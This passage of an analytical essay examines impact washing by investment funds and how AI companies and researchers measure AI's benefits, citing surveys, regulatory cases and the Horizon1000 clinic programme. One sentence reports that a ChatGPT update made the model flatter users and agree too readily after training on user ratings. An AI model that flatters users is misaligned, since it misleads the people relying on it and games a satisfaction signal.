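Many developers also used default values that a UN panel had set, which the rules allowed and which is not fraud. But Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found that every project in their sample used a higher regrowth figure than the best independent estimates, published eight years earlier. Some projects left their fuel purchase records out of their calculations. Choosing the most profitable value that the rules allow is a much milder form of gaming than inventing survey answers.

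Outsiders can seldom tell from one inflated figure whether its author was mistaken or opportunistic. They can learn more from the response to a better estimate. The Millennium Villages' researchers withdrew their comparison of child deaths, but the project kept claiming credit for the spread of mobile phones.

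## Impact washing and the evidence for it

Impact washing means claiming social or environmental impact that the claimant's evidence does not support. An outsider can therefore identify it without knowing whether the claimant was mistaken or dishonest. "Impact" here has its strict meaning, the part of an outcome that would not have happened otherwise. Most research on impact washing concerns investment funds, which market themselves to the public as having impact and publish their claims in prospectuses and brochures.

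### Greenwashing, gaming and over-optimism

Greenwashing is a broader term for misleading claims about how environmentally friendly a product is, and regulators also use it for claims about ethics. A fund that promises to avoid oil companies and then buys shares in one is greenwashing, even if it never said that avoiding them would cut emissions. A fund is impact washing if it holds only wind and solar companies, as promised, but tells its customers without evidence that their money has cut emissions. A check of the fund's holdings would not reveal this.

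Gaming a metric means manipulating how the number is produced, while impact washing means using the number to claim more benefit than it shows. The clinic staff in Burkina Faso who invented consultations were gaming. A donor who took an accurate count of consultations and reported it as the number of lives improved would be impact washing.

Over-optimism is a mistaken expectation. An investor who backs a chain of clinics may sincerely expect child deaths in the district to halve, and can say so without claiming any impact. If the investor later reports, without checking, that the clinics halved child deaths, that is impact washing, even if the investor believes it. Sincerity affects how much blame the investor deserves, but it doesn't help the customers who relied on the claim.

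### Company impact and investor impact

Funds often claim the impact of the companies they own as if it were the investor's. Company impact is the change that a company's activities cause. Investor impact is the change that an investor causes by putting money into the company. Suppose a solar company connects 5,000 homes to electricity, and 1,000 of them would have got a grid connection anyway, so the company's impact is 4,000 homes. Without a certain fund's money, the company would have raised most of the capital elsewhere, and its impact would have been 3,600 homes. The fund's impact is

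4,000 − 3,600 = 400 homes

Estimating this figure requires two counterfactuals, one for the households and one for the company's finances. When a fund buys existing shares on a stock exchange, its impact may be close to zero, because the money goes to the previous owner of the shares. If enough funds favour a company, its share price may rise and raising money may become cheaper, but economists disagree about how much difference this makes.

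### Hard cases

If the company would have connected all 5,000 homes without the fund, the fund can still accurately report that "companies in our portfolio connected 5,000 homes", and an auditor could verify the figure. Telling investors that "your money connected 5,000 homes" would be impact washing. Many reports fall in between, putting the accurate sentence under a heading such as "Our impact". A fair way to judge them is by what an ordinary reader would conclude.

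Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academics who study green investing about the effect of putting €10,000 for ten years into a stock market fund that meets the EU's climate criteria. Seventy-six percent of the investors agreed that this would make a relevant contribution to cutting emissions, while 62 percent of the academics disagreed. The median investor expected to offset 10 percent of an average German's emissions, or about 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the ten years. The median academic expected 2 percent, and the most common answer among academics was zero.

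When they explained their answers, the investors mostly described what the companies in the fund do, while the academics mostly discussed whether the investment would change that. Nobody has measured the fund's true effect, so the academics' view is only a benchmark. But the survey suggests that many readers will take a portfolio's figures as the effect of their own money unless the fund tells them otherwise.

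The definition also gives some uncomfortable results. If a fund claims, without checking, that it created jobs, the claim is impact washing even if a later trial shows that it did. A claim based on a sound trial whose result turns out to be wrong is not impact washing, but repeating the claim after learning of the error would be. A fund that has "impact" in its name but makes no further claim is a borderline case, because the name implies a change without specifying one that could be checked against evidence.

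### Reviews of what funds claim

The 2° Investing Initiative (2DII), a research group that has long argued for tighter rules on impact claims, carried out the largest European review of such claims in this literature. Between March and June 2023, it reviewed the marketing of the 454 largest environmentally focused funds with documents in English or French. According to 2DII's *Market review of environmental impact claims of retail investment funds in Europe*, 27 percent of them, or about 120 funds, made claims about environmental impact, and none of those funds gave enough evidence to satisfy EU guidance on unfair commercial practices. Most of the claims that 2DII judged false equated the company's impact with the investor's, most of those it judged unclear lacked supporting information, and most of those it judged generic were fund names that included the word "impact".

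No fund passed the review, so it can't separate careful funds from careless ones. The reviewers also read only what funds published, so a fund with good but unpublished evidence would have failed. The review is therefore strong evidence that buyers could not check the claims, and weaker evidence that nothing supported them. 2DII's earlier *EU Retail Funds' Environmental Impact Claims Do Not Comply with Regulatory Guidance* covered 230 funds and found that 52 percent made impact claims and that 99 percent of those claims did not comply with guidance. The fall to 27 percent in the later review does not show that funds became more careful, because 2DII chose the two samples differently.

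Nearly three-quarters of the 454 funds made no impact claim. American funds are similar. In *Decoding Sustainable Investment Strategies*, Yang and Yasuda (2025) trained a language model to sort the prospectuses of 1,523 sustainable funds, which held $1.7 trillion in 2023, by their stated aims. Funds that use sustainability data to improve returns held 88 percent of the money, funds that avoid certain companies on moral grounds held 10 percent, and funds that aim to change what companies do held 2 percent. Critics who fault the first two groups for failing to cut emissions are judging most of those funds by a goal they never claimed.

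Funds that call themselves impact funds do promise impact. In *The Impact of Impact Funds*, Scheitza, Busch and Metzler checked 185 of them against an established list of requirements for investments that generate impact, and only a third met the requirements. The share was higher among funds that invest in private companies than among those that hold listed shares and bonds. This makes sense, since private companies are more likely to receive new money from a fund and to have few other sources of it. Meeting the requirements shows that a fund could plausibly have an impact, but does not measure that impact.

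### What impact funds reward

Funds also reveal their priorities through what they pay their staff for. For *Operationalizing Impact*, a Wharton School research brief, Brown, Klein and Wry (2025) asked managers of 222 impact funds how far they agreed with six statements about financial returns and the same six about impact, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Financial returns | Impact |
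|---|---|---|
| Marketing to investors emphasises it | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| The fund's partners emphasise it | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Expertise in it earns senior managers' respect | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Staff are extremely well trained to assess it | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Contributing to it brings bonuses or promotion | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Carried interest depends on it | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The balance shifts from impact to returns as the statements move from talk to training and pay. The gap between the two is widest for carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that its managers keep, which is often their largest reward. But a share of profits can be expected to follow returns, and the gap in bonuses is much smaller.

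Brown and colleagues suggest that some of these funds are impact washing, and that others hesitate to tie money to something they can't measure well. That hesitation is defensible because, in the multitask model, a bonus tied to a poor indicator can do more harm than no bonus. A manager paid by the number of jobs created, for example, would have an incentive to inflate the count. The model also predicts that strong rewards for returns will draw effort away from impact, so the funds may neglect impact even if their managers care about it. Only a quarter of the firms contacted completed the survey. If the more committed funds were more likely to answer, the typical gap is larger than the survey found.

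### Similar promises and different results

*The Role of ESG Narratives and Mandatory ESG Fund Disclosure* (Kohl, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of promises with results. (ESG, short for "environmental, social and governance", is the usual label for sustainability in finance.) Kohl studied 164 private impact funds from a widely used industry list, of which 121 aimed for returns at or above the market rate and 43 accepted less. The list was split about evenly between the two types in 2012, but by 2025 only 26 percent of the funds accepted lower returns.

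The two types made similar claims about impact and largely met their financial targets, but their impact reports were very different. The table gives each type's median on the three measures funds reported most often, per $1 million under management.

| Reported result | Market returns or above | Below-market returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 7.7 | 38.3 | 80% lower |
| Affordable homes developed | 1.1 | 12.1 | 90% lower |
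| Tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided | 499 | 1,569 | 68% lower |

These figures come from the funds' own reports, which use no common method and don't subtract what would have happened anyway. A small fund that pays for a tenth of a housing project and counts every home will look ten times as effective as a fund that counts only its share. Below-market funds are mostly smaller, with a median of $77 million against $300 million, so this may make them look more effective than they are. The averages are also far above the medians. Below-market funds report an average of 598 jobs per $1 million but a median of 38, so a few funds must be reporting very large numbers. Comparing medians also doesn't adjust for industry, and a fund that backs software firms will create fewer jobs per dollar than one that lends to farms.

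The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but an investor who read only the funds' claims would not have expected one at all, which matters more for impact washing. Third-party checks would have helped, but among funds of similar size and type, those seeking market returns were 18 percentage points less likely to have them.

### Why it persists

Investors soon notice if a fund promises an 8 percent return and earns 4 percent, because they receive the money. They don't see the missing jobs firsthand if it promises to create 1,000 and creates 100, and the fund can usually point to some other number. Kohl argues that this difference lets funds exaggerate their impact but not their returns, and drives out the funds that take impact most seriously.

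The argument follows the economist George Akerlof's analysis of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Suppose that one fund does a lot of good and earns 2 percentage points a year less than the market, because it backs projects that ordinary investors turn down. Another does little good and earns half a point less. Investors would accept either sacrifice if they knew which fund they were buying. Since they can't tell, and think the two equally likely, the most they will give up is the average:

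(2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 points

The better fund can't operate on these terms, so it must lower its ambitions or close. Once investors realise that only weaker funds are left, they will give up only half a point of return. Nobody then offers the better fund, even though some investors would have bought it.

This argument assumes that investors would pay more for more impact if they could see it, but the evidence is discouraging. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) asked experienced private investors from a Dutch shareholders' association to choose between an ordinary fund and a sustainable one with the same risk and past returns. A €1,000 investment in the sustainable fund saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide for some participants and 5 tonnes for others. The researchers bought real emission reductions to match, and made real investments for ten participants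 chosen at random. They measured the extra one-off fee that participants would pay for the sustainable fund.

| What the better fund offered | Smaller advantage | Tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon savings (0.5 or 5 tonnes) | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Higher past return (0.5 or 5 points a year) | €12.82 | €121.22 |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. Nearly all participants could recall the exact savings afterwards, so they had not overlooked the number. The second row comes from a separate group that compared funds by past returns, and it shows that the method can detect a response when there is one. Heeb and colleagues repeated the carbon experiment with 125 wealthy people who specialise in impact investing. These investors offered €48.38 for the smaller saving and €49.64 for the larger.

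People who saw two sustainable funds side by side did offer 28 percent more for the one with ten times the impact. But when the researchers cut both funds' impact to a tenth, the offers hardly changed. Investors seem to pay for the good feeling of picking the greenest option, whatever it achieves. A fund company can therefore charge nearly as much for a little impact as for a lot, and can make a weak product look good by placing it next to a weaker one.

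Two other experiments, which Heeb and colleagues discuss, found that people did pay more when companies gave more to charity. In those experiments the benefit was measured in euros or dollars, which people can weigh against a fee more easily than tonnes of gas. Stating impact in money might therefore make investors more sensitive to it, although it would also give funds another estimate to inflate.

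Better information changes some decisions. In the German survey, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder showed a random group of investors a summary of the academics' views, and the average extra annual fee these investors would pay for the green fund fell from 0.61 to 0.47 percent of the investment. Most still preferred the green fund to an ordinary one. Some may not want to own polluting companies, which is reasonable whether or not the fund has any impact.

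### Mandatory labels in the EU

Since March 2021 the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required every fund sold there to place itself in one of three categories. Article 6 funds have no sustainability aims, Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective. Funds in higher categories must disclose more, and national regulators can impose penalties. The early definitions were vague and enforcement was weak. After regulators tightened the rules in 2022, many funds moved to a lower category, and by 2023 only 3.2 percent of EU funds were in Article 9.

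Kohl collected 450,000 fund factsheets and classified each fund by whether it presented sustainability only as a route to higher returns or also stated an impact aim. In the early 2010s, almost no sustainability-themed funds stated an impact aim. After the EU rules arrived, about 17 percent did. Fund companies often sell versions of the same fund inside and outside the EU, and the versions under the EU rules became almost 50 percentage points more likely than the others to state an impact aim. That effect is hard to reconcile with a rise to only 17 percent overall, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

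Before the rules, funds that stated an impact aim attracted less new money than similar funds that promised returns. Afterwards, the gap essentially closed. Funds with an impact aim also shifted their holdings toward companies with lower ESG risk scores, but these scores measure threats to a company's finances, not the company's effect on the world. The funds also did better on a separate measure of environmental benefit, but it was available only for the years after the rules, so it can't show that the rules caused the difference.

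*Does the EU Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation Mitigate Greenwashing* also reports less greenwashing in Article 9 funds, but no significant fall in Article 8 funds. In 2DII's 2023 review, however, Article 9 funds made up more than two-thirds of the funds with impact claims and accounted for three-quarters of the false or generic claims. Scheitza and colleagues found that impact funds in Article 9 were no more likely than other impact funds to meet the study's requirements. These results are compatible because an Article 9 fund must have a sustainable objective and describe it, which makes it different from other funds, but it does not have to prove that its money caused any change.

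Some stated aims do lead to action. Yang and Yasuda found that American companies reduced their carbon intensity, or emissions relative to the size of their business, after impact funds bought their shares, compared with similar companies that the funds had not bought. They found no such change after purchases by the other two kinds of sustainable fund. Impact funds also voted more often for shareholder proposals that demanded results instead of reports. The funds may have picked companies that were about to improve anyway, and with $29 billion between them they are too small to change much, but the finding is evidence against dismissing every impact fund as marketing.

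Kohl also ran an experiment on how labels affect buyers. In it, 257 members of a German shareholders' association and readers of an investment magazine chose between an ordinary fund and two sustainable ones. When one sustainable fund promised impact with moderate returns and the other promised that sustainability would raise returns, participants were 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the impact fund to the ordinary one than participants who saw no such statements. They expected lower returns from the impact fund but no more impact.

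The same people then chose again with the EU category shown on each fund. They now expected more impact from the Article 9 fund, and the share who preferred it to the ordinary fund rose by roughly 6 percentage points. This recovered roughly a third of the lost demand, but demand was still less than half the level among people who saw no statements. Some participants said they distrusted the categories because enforcement had been poor. The key group had only 73 people, so the size of the recovery is uncertain, but the result is evidence that a regulator-backed label can make investors believe a claim they would otherwise ignore. Whether they should believe it depends on how strictly the regulator checks it.

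### Court penalties in Australia

Australia has relied more on the courts. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, has won four penalties for greenwashing.

| Company | Year | What went wrong | Penalty (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | 2024 | Options described as excluding fossil fuels, gambling and alcohol held 19 companies in those industries | 11.3 |
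| Vanguard | 2024 | A large share of an "Ethically Conscious" fund had no ethical screening | 12.9 |
| Active Super | 2025 | The pension fund held gambling, coal and oil sands investments that it said it had excluded | 10.5 |
| Fiducian | 2026 | A fund that said it aimed to avoid harmful activities held fossil fuel companies | 7.3 |

ASIC's *Court orders Fiducian Investment Management Services to pay $7.3 million penalty* (2026) calls the penalty the first against a fund operator for failing to oversee its own sustainability claims. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *In the matter of Fiducian Investment Management Services Pty Ltd* (2026), the company opened its ethical fund because its financial advisers feared losing clients who wanted an ethical option. It put the money into other managers' funds, which were allowed to invest in fossil fuel companies and at various times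 held shares in BHP, Woodside and Shell. One senior manager replied that "ESG is still a fad" when an email raised the problem in 2021.

The fund had 453 investors over its lifetime and about A$15.6 million when it closed, so the penalty was nearly half of its assets. Fiducian had already lost A$737,000 running it. Both sides agreed that the company had been careless but not deliberately dishonest, and that there was no evidence of direct financial loss to investors. The court accepted that investors had lost the chance to make an informed choice between this fund and other ethical funds. It set the penalty to deter both Fiducian and other companies from similar conduct.

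All four cases were about what a fund held or how it screened its investments, which a court can settle by comparing a list of shares with a promise. In ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty*, its then deputy chair, Sarah Court, said that sustainability claims "need to reflect the true position". That standard is workable for holdings but much harder to apply to a claim that a fund cut emissions, since a judge would have to decide what the companies would have done without the fund, which none of the four cases required.

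Such penalties probably make funds more careful about what they say, but a fund can also comply by deleting a promise or by accurately describing an ineffective portfolio. In *Time to introduce impact-risk statements*, Islam (2026) argues that accurate disclosure does not guarantee any benefit. Drawing on a review of 56 studies, Islam lists ways an honest fund can still fail, such as not achieving the intended benefit, harming people, or lacking evidence that the investment improved anything.

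Islam proposes that funds making explicit impact claims publish a short statement of these risks and later report which ones materialised. The statement would cover what could prevent the impact, who might be harmed, how the fund will demonstrate results, who is accountable, and how affected communities can object. A fund that has already disclosed how it might fail will find it harder to report only successes. But the fund would write the statement itself, and none of the five questions directly covers what would have happened without its money. Regulators could easily add that question, though they would still need someone independent to check the answers.

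## What companies and researchers count as AI benefit

A benefit claim is a statement that an AI system makes people or society better off. Impact funds get most of their figures from the companies they own, but an AI company can collect much of its own data because its software records what people do with it. The numbers used to support benefit claims come from different points on the results chain, and each requires a further assumption to show that anyone is better off.

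| What someone counts | What must also be true for people to be better off |
|---|---|
| Test scores | Real users ask similar questions and act on the answers |
| Deployment, such as clinics supplied | Staff use the system, and it suits their work |
| Users | The system helps them more than whatever they would have used instead |
| User satisfaction | Users can tell good help from bad |
| Time saved | The estimate is right, and people put the time to good use |
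| Outcomes, such as fewer deaths | The change would not have happened anyway |
| Net effect on society | The total includes the harms, even to people who never use the system |

A claim that starts near the top of the table also depends on most of the premises below it. Test scores come before any output because they describe a system that may not have any users yet. Deployment and user totals are outputs, and satisfaction and time saved fall somewhere between outputs and outcomes.

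### Test scores, user totals and certificates

In May 2025 OpenAI published *HealthBench*, a test of how well AI models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for a good reply. OpenAI's best model at the time scored 60 percent, against 32 percent for its older GPT-4o, with another OpenAI model marking the answers. The doctors' criteria make the test a reasonable measure of answer quality. But a good answer about a feverish child may not help if the parent can't get the child to a clinic, or if a neighbour who is a nurse would have given the same advice.

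User totals at least concern real people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The company counts them from its own records, and someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who works with the system all day. Still, people who get nothing from a chatbot mostly stop using it, so continued use is some evidence that it helps them. Enrolment in a free course that a job centre recommends is weaker evidence, because the trainees may have had little choice. So is use of software that starts by itself, such as the AI summaries Google places above its search results. People also return to things that are bad for them, or that help only in the short run, like a chatbot that writes a student's essays.

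The total benefit a company adds depends on what its users would do without it, including switching to a competitor. If ChatGPT disappeared, most of its users would probably move to a rival chatbot within days, so any one chatbot may have a small impact even if chatbots in general have a large benefit.

Companies also count people trained in AI skills. In 2025 Microsoft set out to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years, and OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. These are outputs, like the invented job-training charity's 1,000 trainees, and they raise the same doubts about how much a certificate requires and whether it leads to a better job. More of the companies' trainees than the charity's would probably have learned the skills anyway, since people can learn to use a chatbot by using it. The training also wins customers for the companies, whether or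 not the trainees gain anything.

### Horizon1000

Horizon1000 has the clearest deployment target. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched it in January 2026 to bring AI tools to primary care clinics in Africa, starting in Rwanda, and committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. *Expanding access to health care through AI* (Gates, 2026) states the goal as reaching 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. That is $50,000 per clinic, although some of it will arrive as software and advice. Neither partner defined "reach", which could mean anything from installing a tool to changing how nurses treat patients.

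The partners have described only in general terms how they will judge the programme. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) promises "measuring success by what meaningfully improves care for patients" and for health workers. Cullinan's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that Gates told the World Economic Forum he wanted care of much higher quality and, "if possible, twice as efficient". These are better goals than a number of clinics, but they came without an indicator or a baseline. The clinic target has a number and a deadline, so managers under pressure will find it easier to work towards. In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan.

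The case for trying is strong. Gates writes that sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million health workers, and that poor care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. A tool that helped an overworked nurse follow treatment guidelines could do a lot of good. The doubts are mostly about what happens just after deployment. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) points to unreliable electricity and internet connections, and to maintenance costs that health systems may not be able to cover once the initial funding runs out.

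The baseline will also need care. Gates says that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, and that closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace. But Cullinan reports that Rwanda's technology minister said at the same forum that the country had almost reached its goal of quadrupling its health workforce within four years. It is hard to see how both claims can be right. If the minister is right, care in Rwandan clinics should improve by 2028 with or without AI, and a before-and-after comparison would credit AI with improvements made by the new health workers.

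A before-and-after comparison could also understate the benefit of AI, because rich countries have cut billions from health aid. The Gates Foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, but its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the cuts. A clinic that gained a useful AI tool but lost its supply of drugs would look worse afterwards. Since 1,000 clinics can't all receive the tools at once, the partners could choose by lottery which go first and use the others as a comparison group.

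The Gates Foundation already pays for evaluations of this kind. Its *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced $60 million, shared with two other foundations, to test AI health tools in poorer countries, partly through randomized trials. That is more than Horizon1000's whole budget. The paper explains the funding by noting that only four of 86 randomized trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers have since run a trial in Kenyan clinics, but the announcement does not commit Horizon1000 to one.

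### Satisfaction and time saved

Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot office assistant in late 2024, and reported the next year that 72 percent of users were satisfied or very satisfied. The department, not Microsoft, produced the figure. Staff can judge whether a drafted email reads well, but it is harder for them to judge a summary of a long document, because they would have to read the document to notice what is missing.

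Satisfaction also becomes a less reliable measure when developers train on it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a fairly clear case of Goodhart's law.

Estimates of the time AI saves come from workers or, more recently, from the AI model itself. For *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025), OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, and users typically said its tools saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and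 Claude shortened tasks by about 80 percent.

Anthropic acknowledged that the method misses the time people spend outside the conversation, for example on checking the result. If checking takes half an hour, the saving on the average task is

90 − 18 − 30 = 42 minutes

instead of 72. If the user would never have done the task without AI, nothing is saved, and the task has cost 48 minutes. It may have been worth doing anyway, but the benefit is then the finished work, which an estimate of time saved does not value.

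Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest when it uses its own model, Claude, to estimate how useful Claude is. But nobody could interview the people behind 100,000 conversations, and workers guess at how much time they save too. Anthropic also compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for software tasks, and found them only somewhat less accurate than developers' own forecasts. The estimates are weakest where Claude had to infer what the user would have done without it, because transcripts rarely show this. Comparisons over time are harder to interpret, because each new model changes both the help users receive and the way its value is estimated.

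Trials that time the work directly have sometimes contradicted workers' impressions of how much time they saved. Even a correct figure doesn't show how the saved time is used. If a nurse saves an hour of paperwork, she might see more patients or go home on time, or the clinic might manage with fewer nurses. All three could count as benefits, but to different people.

### Claims about outcomes

The Global Fund, which finances much of the world's work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, spent $170 million over four years on AI systems that screen people for tuberculosis. Its head, Peter Sands, said at the same forum that this was having a "very significant impact". The $170 million is an input, and Sands gave no figure for the impact. But his example makes the claim plausible. Mobile clinics screened Sudanese refugees in camps in Chad that had no radiologists, so without AI, in practice,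 nobody would have interpreted the scans. That is a clearer counterfactual than most AI benefit claims have. The claim still needs evidence that people with tuberculosis then received treatment, which is known to work.

Google's 2025 environmental report contains a more typical claim, about a mapping tool that estimates how much electricity solar panels could produce on a roof. According to the report, the tool helped partners cut 6 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what the tool's computing emitted. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, followed the footnotes and found that this figure was the whole saving from every solar installation the tool assisted. Many homeowners would have bought panels without it.

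The tool is probably still good for the climate. If it caused only one installation in 100, it saved about 60,000 tonnes of emissions, 60 times the emissions from its computing. But Google published a figure that assumes the tool caused every installation, and the actual share could be 1 percent or 30 percent. A fund makes the same mistake when it claims credit for every home that a solar company connects, though Google worded its claim carefully and disclosed the basis in a footnote.

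### The review of climate claims

Joshi's February 2026 review collected 154 claims that AI cuts emissions and recorded the strongest evidence cited for each. Twenty-six percent cited published academic research, 29 percent cited corporate publications, 8 percent cited other sources, such as the media or campaign groups, and 36 percent cited nothing.

A claim with a citation could still lack evidence. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reported that AI tools can prevent up to half of the material waste in construction. Joshi traced this figure to the website of a cost-estimating company, which gave no evidence for it.

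Campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., commissioned and published the review, and it uses their language. Its sample is also small and uneven. The 154 claims come from eight sources: four from Microsoft or one of its staff, two chapters of the same IEA report, one from Google and one academic article. The review examined what each claim cited without testing whether the claim was true. An uncited claim may still be true, and a cited paper may have been misread. CAAD, a coalition against climate disinformation that also published the review, nevertheless announced that 74 percent of the claims were "unproven". Joshi is more careful, and accepts that many of the examples cite published work and that some involve measured reductions.

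The review's other main finding is that 150 of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind or analyzes satellite images, while much of the expected growth in energy use comes from generative systems such as chatbots. Joshi's "traditional" category is a little too broad, because it includes chatbots trained on a narrow set of documents and 17 claims whose type of AI was unclear. But the general point is sound. The savings from a wind forecast don't depend on anyone building a chatbot, so they can't justify the chatbot's emissions. One of the four claims about general-purpose generative AI was that programmers write code up to 55 percent faster with it, which has no obvious connection to the climate.

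The most ambitious claims are about net effect. In November 2023, Google's *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023) said that AI had the potential to mitigate 5 to 10 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, citing a report with Boston Consulting Group. Google used the figure again in April 2025, in a policy document aimed at the European Union. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post in which the consultants had extrapolated from their experience with clients. The word "potential" makes the figure a forecast rather than a claim of impact, but policymakers could easily mistake it for a research finding.

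The figure also covers only the savings. A net figure would subtract the emissions of data centres, which used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. *Not greenwashing, but still…* (Le Goff, 2025) describes two less visible harms: companies can use AI to speed up polluting activities, such as drilling for oil, and a more efficient technology can attract so much extra use that total emissions rise.

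The companies have independent support for their general position. The IEA concluded in 2025 that using AI in the energy sector could save far more emissions than AI's electricity use produces, even after allowing for some extra consumption, if governments and companies create the right conditions. Joshi did not examine the modelling behind such totals, so the review can't refute them, but it weakens them because the modellers draw on many of the same case studies.

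### What researchers count

Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that researchers' incentives are poor too, even though researchers have no product to sell. Several major AI conferences have special tracks for work that benefits society, and a paper scores best there if it both introduces a new method and deploys it. Once a system is deployed, its developers have earned most of the credit, and reviewers seldom ask for strong evidence that it helped. Wilder and Zhou warn that this encourages researchers to "toss ML models over the fence" to a charity or agency and move on.

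The partner organisation may lose out in several ways. Researchers may steer a project toward a problem that needs a new method, when the partner would gain more from a simple method. The system may be too complicated to maintain after the students who built it graduate. The researchers may also measure whatever the system already records, such as how many people opened a health message, without evidence that opening messages makes people healthier.

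Wilder and Zhou also criticise before-and-after comparisons, which are common when a partner does not want a randomized trial. Suppose a clinic correctly diagnoses 60, 62 and 64 percent of patients in the three years before an AI system arrives, and 65, 66 and 67 percent in the three years after. The average rises by 4 points, from 62 to 66 percent. But the clinic was already improving by 2 points a year, and on that trend it would have reached 66, 68 and 70 percent, an average of 68. Relative to the trend, the system has made things 2 points worse. The trend might not have continued, since the easy improvements may have run out, but extending it is a better guess than assuming that nothing would have changed.

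The paper is an argument and does not measure how common these failings are. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) provides some counts for one part of the field, from a review of 112 papers on "agentic AI for social good", meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act toward a goal in areas such as health and disaster response. The table shows how those papers evaluated their proposals.

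| Main evidence | Papers | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual study | 36 | The idea is coherent |
| Simulation | 30 | The system works in a model of the world |
| Offline benchmark | 12 | The system performs a task on stored data |
| User study | 11 | People can use it, and how they respond |
| Field study | 5 | It works in its real setting |
| Other, including literature reviews | 18 | Depends on the paper |

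Only 28 of the papers reported any test in the real world, and 23 of those tests were small. Fourteen papers named a specific country, city or population that the system was for. The largest group, 39 papers, was about peace, justice and public institutions. Only one of those named a specific place, although a system that advises a court depends on which court it serves.

Two language models did most of the coding from titles and abstracts alone, so they would have missed a test that appeared only in the body of a paper. One of the researchers checked 50 papers by hand, deliberately including difficult cases, and agreed with each model on deployment 70 percent of the time. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the shortage of field studies is too large for coding errors to explain.

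Nemkova and colleagues found very little deployment, while Wilder and Zhou worry that the field is too keen on it. Both can be right, because researchers may get credit for deploying a system without proof that it helps, and also for invoking a social good without deploying anything. Rewarding deployment more would not help much. Nemkova and colleagues instead ask researchers to match their evidence to their claims, so that a simulation supports a claim about coordination but not one about a community's welfare.

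### The case for counting outputs early

Early counts are still useful. The software produces them automatically, which makes them fast and cheap. The American job-training trial took ten years to produce its final report, while AI companies replace their best models within months. A trial that long would evaluate a system that nobody still used. Its results might carry over to newer models, but funders would have no guidance while they waited.

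Early counts can also rule out a benefit. Suppose Horizon1000 supplies 1,000 clinics, 70 percent of them have reliable power and internet, and staff use the tools in half of those. Then at most

1,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 350 clinics

can benefit, however good the model is. Usage records would reveal this within weeks, and would show whether to spend the next dollar on batteries or on training. If nobody uses the tools, there is no need for a trial.

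Waiting for proof also has drawbacks. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates argues that introducing AI in Africa only after rich countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. The argument is strongest where the alternative is no care at all, as in the camps in Chad. It is weaker where a nurse already gives decent care and a tool that presents wrong answers as certain could make it worse, because wide use would then harm more patients.

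A sensible compromise is to use different evidence at different stages. Wilder and Zhou recommend small pilots to learn whether a system is practical and what goes wrong, as long as researchers don't present the results as proof of impact. The $60 million evaluation fund follows a similar order. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* offer two funding routes. According to the grants website Granted AI, the first gives up to $1 million to study usability, safety and how a tool fits into daily work, and the second gives up to $3 million to measure the impact of tools ready for wide use.

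Usage records would lose much of their value if a clinic's funding came to depend on them. A nurse could open the tool after the patient had gone home, much as staff in Burkina Faso filled in their registers.

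## Trials that compare AI's effect on work with its effect on people

A tool can improve someone's work without making anyone else better off. Two studies at the same group of Kenyan clinics found clear gains in the quality of medical records but no measurable gain in patients' health.

### Fewer errors in the records

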